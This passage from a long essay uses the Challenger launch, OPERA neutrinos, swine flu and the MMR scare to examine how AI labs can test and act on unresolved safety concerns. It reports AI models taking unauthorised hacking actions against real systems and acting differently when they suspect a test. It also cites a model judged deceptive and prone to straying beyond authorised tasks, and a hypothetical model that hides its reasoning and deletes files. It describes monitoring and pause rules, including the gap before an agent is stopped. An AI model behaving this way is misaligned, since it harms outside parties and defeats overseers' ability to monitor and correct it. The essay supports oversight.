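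Most of the dissenters apparently did not think they had found an error. They wanted more checks first, including a second way of timing the arrivals and an independent statistical analysis, which could have taken several months. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign, thought her colleagues were relying too much on outsiders to find any mistake. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she said.

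Outsiders sent useful suggestions, and in November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN, which removed any doubt about when the neutrinos had set off. About 20 neutrinos reached Italy, again too early (CERN, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*).

The fault was in the timing equipment, which both measurements had used. In December the team measured how long a time signal took to travel down an 8-kilometre optical fibre to the detector's underground clock. The signal took 73 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) longer than in 2006 because of a bad connection. This made the clock late, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that the clock also ran slightly fast, which had the opposite effect, and that the two faults together explained an error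 of about 60 nanoseconds.

The team worked out when the connection had gone wrong by using cosmic-ray particles that pass through both OPERA and another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, later corrected) compares the two detectors' times for the same particles. The difference jumped in about August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the fibre. The team had measured the fibre's delay correctly in 2006 and 2007, but the delay had changed before they timed any of the neutrinos.

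ICARUS, a neighbouring detector with its own timing system, had recorded seven neutrinos from the same short pulses, and all seven arrived when light would have. Physicists could learn more from those seven than from OPERA's 15,000, because a larger sample reduces random error but not an error that affects every measurement equally. By June 2012, four experiments in the same underground laboratory, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

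Hagner was right that outsiders could not have found the bad connection, but an independent statistical analysis of the same data would not have found it either. The experiment's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned in March 2012 after a majority of the collaboration's board voted against them. Ereditato still thought the team had been right to publish an "uncomfortable" result and let others examine it. The order of events is open to criticism, but the team let members refuse to sign, so everyone could see that some had doubts.

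An AI lab would repeat OPERA's November mistake if it reran the engineer's 400 tasks through the same logging software. If that software drops part of the reasoning, the new transcripts will have the same gaps as the old ones. A few dozen runs recorded by a separate program would be better evidence than thousands more recorded by the original software.

### Opponents who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree on what each result would mean before anyone collects data. One such collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and in humans that network is probably in the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about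 it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to that broadcast.

Supporters of both theories worked out the predictions with researchers who favoured neither. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, including criteria for passing and failing, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The supporters then took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

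The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for between half a second and one and a half seconds. The researchers scanned the brains of 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. At least two laboratories used each method. For the MRI and magnetic field data, the researchers used a third to refine their analysis and kept the rest for the real test.

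Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published the results in *Nature*.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person is seeing? | Mainly in the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
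| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | The back stays active throughout | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | A few sites in the back stayed active; the prefrontal cortex responded to pictures appearing but hardly ever to their disappearing |
| Which areas work in step? | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex and areas further back, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory, and a second measure fitted the workspace theory better |

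Each theory therefore failed at something its supporters had agreed was important, yet neither side gave up its theory. One reason is that the experiment tested where in the brain each theory says consciousness arises, and supporters can change that part while keeping the theory's mathematical or computational core. They can also point to gaps in the data, such as having only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas that mattered for integrated information theory's third prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The plan gave some predictions more weight than others but had no formula for combining the results into a verdict. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

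Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Researchers are running a follow-up in monkeys and mice, using the protocol in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

The study's method still seems to me worth copying, because both theories now have specific failures on record, and their supporters helped define what would count as a failure.

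The researchers who ran the Cogitate project first met in 2018, seven years before they published. An AI lab with ten days can't copy the whole procedure, but the engineer and a sceptical colleague could write down their predictions in an afternoon. They would do better to agree on what the lab will do after each possible result than on who will have to concede. A concern that a model is sentient is much harder to test this way, since experts don't agree on what would count as evidence.

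### Three transcripts out of forty

Many concerns about models are about occasional behaviour, so failing to reproduce it may mean very little. Suppose an employee reports that a model deleted files without permission in 3 of 40 transcripts. A colleague reruns the task 100 times and finds no deletions. If the true rate is 7.5 per cent, as in the employee's sample, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.075)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.04 per cent. The colleague may well conclude that the report was wrong.

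But three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 in 40 runs from about 1.6 to 20 per cent. If the true rate were 1.6 per cent, 100 reruns would produce no cases about 20 per cent of the time. If it were 1 per cent, that would happen about 37 per cent of the time.

Before deciding how many reruns to do, the lab should also ask how many transcripts the employee searched to get the 40. If she searched 4,000 and picked out the 40 that looked most suspicious, the rate is 3 in 4,000, or 0.075 per cent, and 100 reruns have about a 93 per cent chance of finding nothing. Searching for suspicious transcripts is a sensible way to find problems, so she may have done nothing wrong.

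| True rate | Chance of no cases in 100 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.04% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.075% | 93% | 80% | 11% |

The 100 clean reruns are more than 2,000 times as likely if the rate is 0.075 per cent as if it is 7.5 per cent, but only about 2.5 times as likely as if it is 1 per cent. They practically rule out a rate of 7.5 per cent but not one of 1 per cent, so the two sides should say in advance which rate they are arguing about.

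The number of runs determines which rates a clean record can rule out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. No cases in 300 runs therefore suggests that the rate is below about 1 per cent, and no cases in 100 that it is below about 3 per cent. Even 1 per cent may be too high, because if customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could delete files in 10,000 of them.

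These limits hold only if the checker notices every case and the reruns resemble the original tasks. If she notices only half the cases, 300 clean runs suggest a rate below about 2 per cent. If all three deletions happened when a disk was nearly full, 300 reruns with plenty of space would not test that condition. If all 140 original runs had been alike and three had gone wrong, the chance that all three would be among the employee's 40 would be only about 2 per cent. The lab should therefore look for a difference in how she chose the transcripts, which version of the model she used, or what tools it had.

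Some bad behaviour is common enough to show up in a short test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in 2026. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, there is a less than 1 per cent chance that the behaviour would be absent from all of 20 similar runs.

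Rates are harder to interpret when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Staff later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. The first stage of that scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Someone planning another hacking test in which the model really can reach the internet needs to know the rate among such tests, which must be much higher than four in 481 million.

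### When a model suspects a test

Reruns that find no problem are less reassuring if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in nearly all cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose the model in the earlier example deletes files in 7.5 per cent of the tasks it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 90 of the 100 reruns, only the other 10 can reveal the problem, and the chance of seeing no deletions rises from 0.04 to 46 per cent. The lab would then need about 3,000 reruns without a deletion, instead of 300, to suggest that the rate in real use is below 1 per cent.

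This is the worst case, since a model may think it is being tested and behave no differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the company's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its assessment's limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

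Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because the model may think nobody real will get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI exercise in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. A lab that follows this advice would take the employee's three bad transcripts seriously whatever the model believed, but give less weight to the 100 clean ones if the model was suspicious.

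The lab can get better evidence by searching records of ordinary work, where the model had less reason to suspect a test. It can also sort the reruns by whether the model mentioned a test and compare the rates of bad behaviour, but this depends on the model writing down its suspicions. If the engineer is right that her model leaves things out of its reasoning, it may leave out its suspicions too, so ordinary work would be a fairer test of her claim. She and her colleagues should agree beforehand how many records to search and how low a rate of bad behaviour would persuade her to drop the claim.

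## What is done while a concern is unresolved

The engineer and her colleagues may agree on a fair test and still have no result by the release date. Searching enough records of ordinary work could take three weeks, and she has ten days. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. The lab could release the model unless she shows that it hides its reasoning, or wait until her colleagues show that it doesn't.

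The less time there is before a release, the more often the outcome depends on the default rule for unresolved concerns. Suppose staff raise 20 concerns in the final two weeks before various releases, and tests settle 5 of them in time. The default determines what happens in the other 15 cases, whether or not the concerns are valid. People often go into release meetings without having agreed on the default, and it can change during the meeting without anyone proposing it.

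### The night before Challenger's launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida was forecast to be 26°F (−3°C) at the space shuttle Challenger's planned launch time the next morning. Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, which *40 years after Challenger*, from The Public's Radio, compares to stacked tin cans. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside.

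The engineers feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past the first ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the rings were at least 53°F.

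NASA's managers challenged this in a long teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed from testimony. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that much more gas had got through on the cold flight. When asked for figures, he had none beyond the charts, although he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back.

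Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the agency already accepted flying with only one dependable ring in each joint. He also objected to adding a temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and said the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

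Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

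The managers had hardly any new evidence when they changed their minds. They discussed tests in which damaged rings had still sealed, but agreed that the effect of cold was a concern and that the data were inconclusive. They had treated inconclusive data as a reason to wait earlier that evening, but now treated them as a reason to launch. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, and that the roles had switched that night without his noticing. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

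Nobody could have proved that the cold would make Challenger's seals fail. Richard Feynman pointed out at the commission's hearings that even on that flight five of the seals had held, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong.

Some participants denied that the burden had shifted. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) quote a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, who thought the discussion was much like an ordinary readiness review. They also quote Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Mason told investigators that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

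The two sides were also partly arguing about different measures. In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later. Mulloy was objecting to a permanent limit that might stop launches for months. By the threshold worked out earlier, a delay of a few hours or days needs much weaker evidence than a permanent limit. If someone had separated the two measures, NASA could have postponed one launch and argued about the limit afterwards.

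Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and did not report it to his superiors. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation, so the default was stricter at the top of NASA than in the meeting that decided the question.

### The temperature data

An important plot in the discussion showed only the seven earlier flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so temperature seemed to have no effect. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the plot beside a version that includes the 16 flights without damage. In that version, all four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 3 of the other 19.

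If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is:

(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.4%

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the four coldest flights stand out only after one has seen the data. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the 23 flights, using logistic regression to estimate how the risk changed with temperature. They estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature they used for the launch. Waiting for a day at 60°F (16°C) would have reduced that to about 2 per cent.

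Both figures are uncertain, especially the first, because no shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F. The statisticians also knew which part had failed when they made these estimates. If the estimates are roughly right, Challenger had about a seven in eight chance of surviving this hazard, so a manager who demanded proof that the shuttle would fail would have launched. Waiting for the warmer day would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points, which was worth doing if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay.

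In his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*, the design expert Edward Tufte blamed the engineers for not making this case. He argued that none of their 13 charts properly linked temperature to damage, and that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing the right chart. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all the earlier flights but didn't have them. They add that Tufte's own chart mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, and that it shows general damage, while the engineers were worried about gas getting past the first ring.

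Boisjoly was defending his own work in that paper, but its point about missing data is strong. A better chart would probably not have been enough either. It would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, but Mulloy accepted that rings were sometimes damaged and relied on one of them holding. The engineers needed a few days to collect the temperatures, and a short postponement would have given them that time.

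### How a possible epidemic became a national programme

In the American swine flu programme of 1976, the false alarm described earlier, the burden of proof was on the other side. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, traced the decisions through files and interviews.

When the government's vaccine advisers met on March 10, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. They didn't share these figures with each other because they considered them personal judgements, not science. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible, and that wording later became stronger.

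| Date in 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | The vaccine advisers | A pandemic is possible |
| March 13 | David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| March 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | There "will" be a major epidemic, with a projected million American deaths |
| March 24 | President Ford, announcing the programme | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |
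| July 19 | Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, to Ford | Still possible, with the probability unknown |

Mathews had also merged two separate uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Neustadt and Fineberg note that some advisers may have thought each was unlikely. If each had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of a deadly pandemic was 1 in 2,500.

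In his memo to his superiors, Sencer asked for a single decision on making the vaccine, planning the campaign, injecting people and watching for the disease. It was due within two weeks, but only production had that deadline, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and had to secure their supply. One of Ford's advisers called the memo "a gun to our head", since a refusal would have leaked. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, remembered seeing no reason to decide twice.

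Russell Alexander, an adviser who favoured caution, asked at the March meeting what evidence would make officials switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered.

The lack of an answer mattered in July, when Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Nobody had found another outbreak, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter, and most specialists thought the danger was shrinking. But as Neustadt and Fineberg observe, an unknown probability can't fall, and Cooper could truthfully say that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was still unknown.

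If officials had written down their estimate of the chance of a pandemic, they could have lowered it as months passed without new cases. Suppose they had started at 10 per cent, and that the chance of no further cases by July was 30 per cent if a pandemic was coming and 95 per cent if the outbreak was harmless. The quiet months would then have reduced the estimate to about 3 per cent. That might still have justified keeping the vaccine ready, but it would have given Ford a reason to reconsider vaccinating everybody.

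Congress had another chance to reconsider in August, when insurers would not cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Then a mysterious lung disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Tests soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare had built support for a bill letting people sue the government instead of the manufacturers, and Congress passed it.

Vaccinations began on October 1. Officials suspended them on December 16 after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and mass vaccination never resumed. Later research put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases among the 40 million or so who received the vaccine. The programme's surveillance system had tracked the syndrome, so this part of the plan worked well, but officials had no agreed way to tell that the pandemic wasn't coming.

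In *Reflections*, the last chapter of the study, Neustadt and Fineberg discuss the main recommendation of a 1977 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office wanted the health department to set formal points for re-evaluating any programme based on very limited data. In 1976, officials could have ordered the vaccine and planned the clinics in March, then decided in September whether to start injections. This would not have delayed the programme, because nobody received an injection before October.

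### What makes a good interim measure

Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and no adviser in 1976 could prove that swine flu would not spread. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't remove this difficulty, but an interim measure can reduce it by letting people act on weak evidence while they collect better evidence.

An interim measure should be proportionate to the evidence and reduce the specific danger reported. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so delaying a release would not have prevented the break-in. If the engineer's model can hide shortcuts from the lab's monitors, it may also be dangerous inside the lab. Her lab should consider limiting what the model can access during testing, as well as postponing the release.

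An interim measure should be easy to undo. A health department can throw away a refrigerated vaccine but cannot take back one it has injected. A model release can sometimes be partly undone. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, though it could not undo the advice users had already followed. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

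A time limit keeps a temporary hold on a release from becoming permanent. But if the hold lapses or renews automatically when the limit is reached, one side, either those who want the release or those who object to it, can get its way by waiting. It is better to have a named person decide again at that point and give reasons.

The measure also needs an end condition that both sides can check. "Until the rings reach 53°F" was such a condition, since anyone could read a thermometer. The engineer's lab could hold the release for up to two weeks while it runs the test with two sets of instructions. If the gap between the two rates is small enough for the engineer to drop her claim, as agreed beforehand, the hold ends at once. If it is large enough to convince her colleagues, the lab adds another monitor or retrains the model before release. If the result falls in between, or the test isn't finished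 in time, the named executive decides.

The pause mentioned earlier, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), worked much like this. The company restored access to its long-running internal model, under monitoring, once it had new tests and stronger safeguards. thezvi recounts in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that the model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Researchers presumably wanted it back, so the pause had a real downside.

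### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI placed the burden of proof on staff who want a suspicious activity to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

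Pausing for an inconclusive alert is proportionate because staff can usually restart a test or training run from a saved point. Under this rule, they would probably have stopped the June 27 hacking test, since they could hardly have concluded that the alert was false. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

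Under OpenAI's older policy, by contrast, a pause depended on first establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. The experts' debate about whether the break-in met the policy's "critical" threshold mattered because the company was supposed to pause development if a model reached that level, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. Such a rule lets work continue while people disagree about whether the threshold was crossed, whereas under the 30-minute rule disagreement is itself a reason to stop.

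OpenAI's rule says that teams are "expected" to pause, which is weaker than requiring it. The company has published no time limit for a pause and no general test for ending one, although it plans to clarify who may approve a restart. It also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the monitoring system, so an agent might have about an hour before anyone stops it, and a capable model in 2026 can do a lot of damage in that time.

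The engineer's report would not start the 30-minute period, which begins when the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert. OpenAI plans a protocol that also covers misbehaviour employees notice, but it has not promised the same default for their reports. A lab could do so for a narrow group of reports, such as when an employee with access to the evidence reports that a model is breaking out of its test environment. The danger is no smaller when a person notices it before the monitoring system does.

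### Longer pauses, and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also stopped some work for much longer. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to systems that met a new security standard, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

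In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

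| What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason or condition for resuming | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training of models intended for release | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | Lasted two weeks |
| Jobs on less secure systems | Moving them to systems that meet the new standard | None stated |
| The largest planned training run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests | None stated |
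| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It had not met the company's alignment standards | OpenAI released a later model instead |

The condition for the paused jobs is the easiest to check, because a security engineer can tell whether a system has the required barriers. "More evidence of alignment" is much vaguer. If OpenAI has not written down which results would be enough, its researchers may argue about the standard after they see the results, when some of them will badly want the run to start.

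The people who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra had the burden of proof, because the model had to meet a standard first. Thiokol's readiness reviews were supposed to work the same way. The model didn't meet the standard, and OpenAI gave up a planned product while Anthropic and Google were releasing strong models. The case doesn't show how OpenAI treats a lone employee's concern, because the reported evidence came from the company's own tests. The engineer's model, by contrast, has passed its tests, and she says they missed something.

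### Lost work, and pressure to call alerts false

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. It also says that the stronger security has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Those delays can affect safety too, because safety researchers use the same systems. OpenAI has moved their work to the secure systems first.

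How disruptive a pause is depends on what it interrupts. Pausing an evaluation for an afternoon may delay work by little more than that afternoon, but stopping a large training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle and may make researchers miss a deadline. The research teams, who may have spent weeks preparing the run, are among the people who must decide within 30 minutes whether the alert is false.

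Suppose a lab has 400 serious alerts a year, of which 10 are real. A careful team pauses work for 9 of the real alerts and 60 of the false ones. A team under pressure pauses for 5 of the real alerts and 10 of the false ones, so it lets 5 real incidents continue, compared with 1 for the careful team. Managers may still prefer the team under pressure because it stops work 15 times instead of 69. Its judgement also looks sound, since almost 99 per cent of the alerts it dismisses are false, close to the careful team's 99.7 per cent.

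The lab can reduce this pressure by letting any paged team order a pause and requiring all of them to agree before dismissing an alert. OpenAI's published wording leaves open whether a single team can dismiss an alert. Managers can also allow time for some pauses when they set release dates, so that a researcher who stops a run for a false alarm doesn't ruin the schedule.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms begin to ignore them. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers a task interrupted by alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most volunteers' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine. If staff at the lab in the example did the same, they would respond to only 1 in 40 warnings.

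Hospitals have this problem with alarms on patient monitors. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that between 85 and 99 per cent of these alarms needed no action from staff. It had received reports of 98 serious incidents involving alarms over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Some nurses had turned alarms down or off, and others had stopped noticing them.

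OpenAI also expects false alerts. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide to a related system for customers, warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity and that a flag only means somebody should review the agent's actions. Inside the company, the 30-minute rule gives some protection against alert fatigue, because staff need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. That would help if the engineer is asleep, but not if the engineer has seen so many false alerts that they dismiss the next one without reading it.

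Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms but increase missed incidents. Paté-Cornell gives a method for calculating the best threshold, though to use it a lab would need to know how its staff respond after a run of false alarms. A lab can also combine alerts that have the same cause, so that 30 agents using the same weakness produce one alert. This reduces the number of alerts without losing information.

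Airports occasionally add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it, and supervisors learn how often screeners miss one. A lab could plant realistic alerts in the same way, as long as staff know about the practice and no test alert delays the response to a real one. OpenAI already plans to test its technical controls regularly with automated probes, and planted alerts would also test the people who respond to alerts.

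## How mistaken warnings gain force

Staff usually forget a false alert from a monitoring system within days, but a mistaken warning from a person can last for decades because people can grow more confident in it without new evidence. In 1976, officials' wording about swine flu became more certain within a fortnight, though the evidence hadn't changed. Publicity, secrecy, a powerful supporter or a badly handled dismissal can all raise confidence in this way. They can raise confidence in a valid warning just as much, so their presence doesn't show that a warning is wrong.

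### Twelve selected children

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a bowel researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the first signs to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In those children the signs had reportedly begun within two weeks of the injection. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved an association.

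Parents often first notice autism in a child's second year, when British children also first received the vaccine, so some will notice it just after the injection by chance. Suppose that 600,000 children a year have the vaccine, that 1 in 500 of them is autistic, and that the parents of half the autistic children, or 600, first notice signs at a random time in the second year. Even if the vaccine were harmless, about 4 per cent of those 600, or 23 a year, would show their first signs within two weeks of the injection, so anyone looking for such children could easily find eight.

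Campaigners against the vaccine and a solicitor preparing to sue its manufacturers had been looking for these families, and several reached the hospital through them. The journalist Brian Deer reported in the *BMJ* in 2011 that 11 of the 12 families had blamed the vaccine at the hospital. The paper reported only eight, leaving out three cases in which the problems had started months after the injection. The omissions made the two-week pattern look much more consistent than it was.

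Researchers tested the claim by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. A Danish study of 537,303 children, published in 2002, found that vaccinated children were 0.92 times as likely to have autism as unvaccinated children. A second Danish study, in 2019, followed 657,461 children and found a ratio of 0.93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The top of that interval corresponds to an increase of about 2 per cent at most, far too small to explain what the parents had seen.

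### Publicity before checking

The medical school held a press conference just before the paper came out. Wakefield told reporters that parents should have the three vaccines given separately until researchers knew more. The paper did not recommend this, and other doctors at the event supported the combined vaccine.

Wakefield had not told *The Lancet*'s readers about his work for the solicitor, work that eventually earned him more than £400,000. A patent application from the previous year also named him as an inventor of a possible rival measles vaccine. Readers who knew of these interests would have wanted to know how he had found the 12 children, although the interests don't make the claim false.

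Newspaper coverage peaked in 2002, after Prime Minister Tony Blair declined to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine. Reporters often gave the two sides similar space. Researchers at Cardiff University found that about half the public thought the evidence was evenly balanced, and only about a quarter knew that most of it favoured the vaccine.

In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. British health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so in the terms of the earlier table, they correctly dismissed a mistaken warning. The harm occurred because the warning also reached parents, who made their own decisions.

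The claim was made at a single press conference, and the first large Danish study appeared more than four years later. The OPERA physicists also announced their result before finding their mistake, but they asked other people to look for errors and gave no advice. Inside a lab, a message to all staff can work like a press conference. If the engineer tells the whole company that the model is lying to its overseers, many colleagues will have taken sides before anyone reruns the 400 tasks. She will also find it harder to back down if the logging software turns out to be at fault.

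Employees still sometimes need publicity. OpenAI dropped its lifelong non-disparagement terms only after Vox reported them. Any reader could check those terms in the document itself, unlike the medical histories of Wakefield's patients.

### Records that other people cannot see

The children's medical records were rightly confidential, so critics could object to the size of the sample and the lack of a comparison group, but they couldn't check whether the paper described the children accurately. Deer's reporting on the legal funding led ten of Wakefield's co-authors to withdraw the paper's interpretation in 2004. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, then held a long hearing that made much of the evidence public.

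Deer compared the paper with those records. The paper described all 12 children as previously normal, but five had earlier signs of developmental problems. It reported regressive autism (in which a child loses skills) in nine, but three of those had no autism diagnosis. In January 2010 the council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and irresponsibly, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper days later. Wakefield denies fraud. The High Court later overturned the council's findings against a senior colleague, John Walker-Smith, because the council's reasoning was inadequate.

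The council's findings make it hard to call Wakefield's own concern legitimate, since a legitimate concern must be raised in good faith. Most of the parents, by contrast, seem to have sincerely reported what they had seen, but they were wrong about the cause.

AI labs create a similar problem when they answer a public warning by referring to confidential tests. Outsiders then have a detailed story from the employee and a denial without evidence from the company. Many will believe the story, even if the tests were excellent. A lab that can't publish its test transcripts can let an outside assessor read them and publish a conclusion, which is more persuasive than another denial.

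### Lysenko and Stalin

Trofim Lysenko, a Ukrainian agronomist, became famous in the late 1920s for vernalisation, the soaking and chilling of winter wheat seeds so that farmers can sow them in spring. The effect is real, but Lysenko also claimed that the technique would greatly increase harvests, and later that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings. He denied that genes existed. His doctrine is the best-known case of political power sustaining a mistaken idea, although it was a promise rather than a warning.

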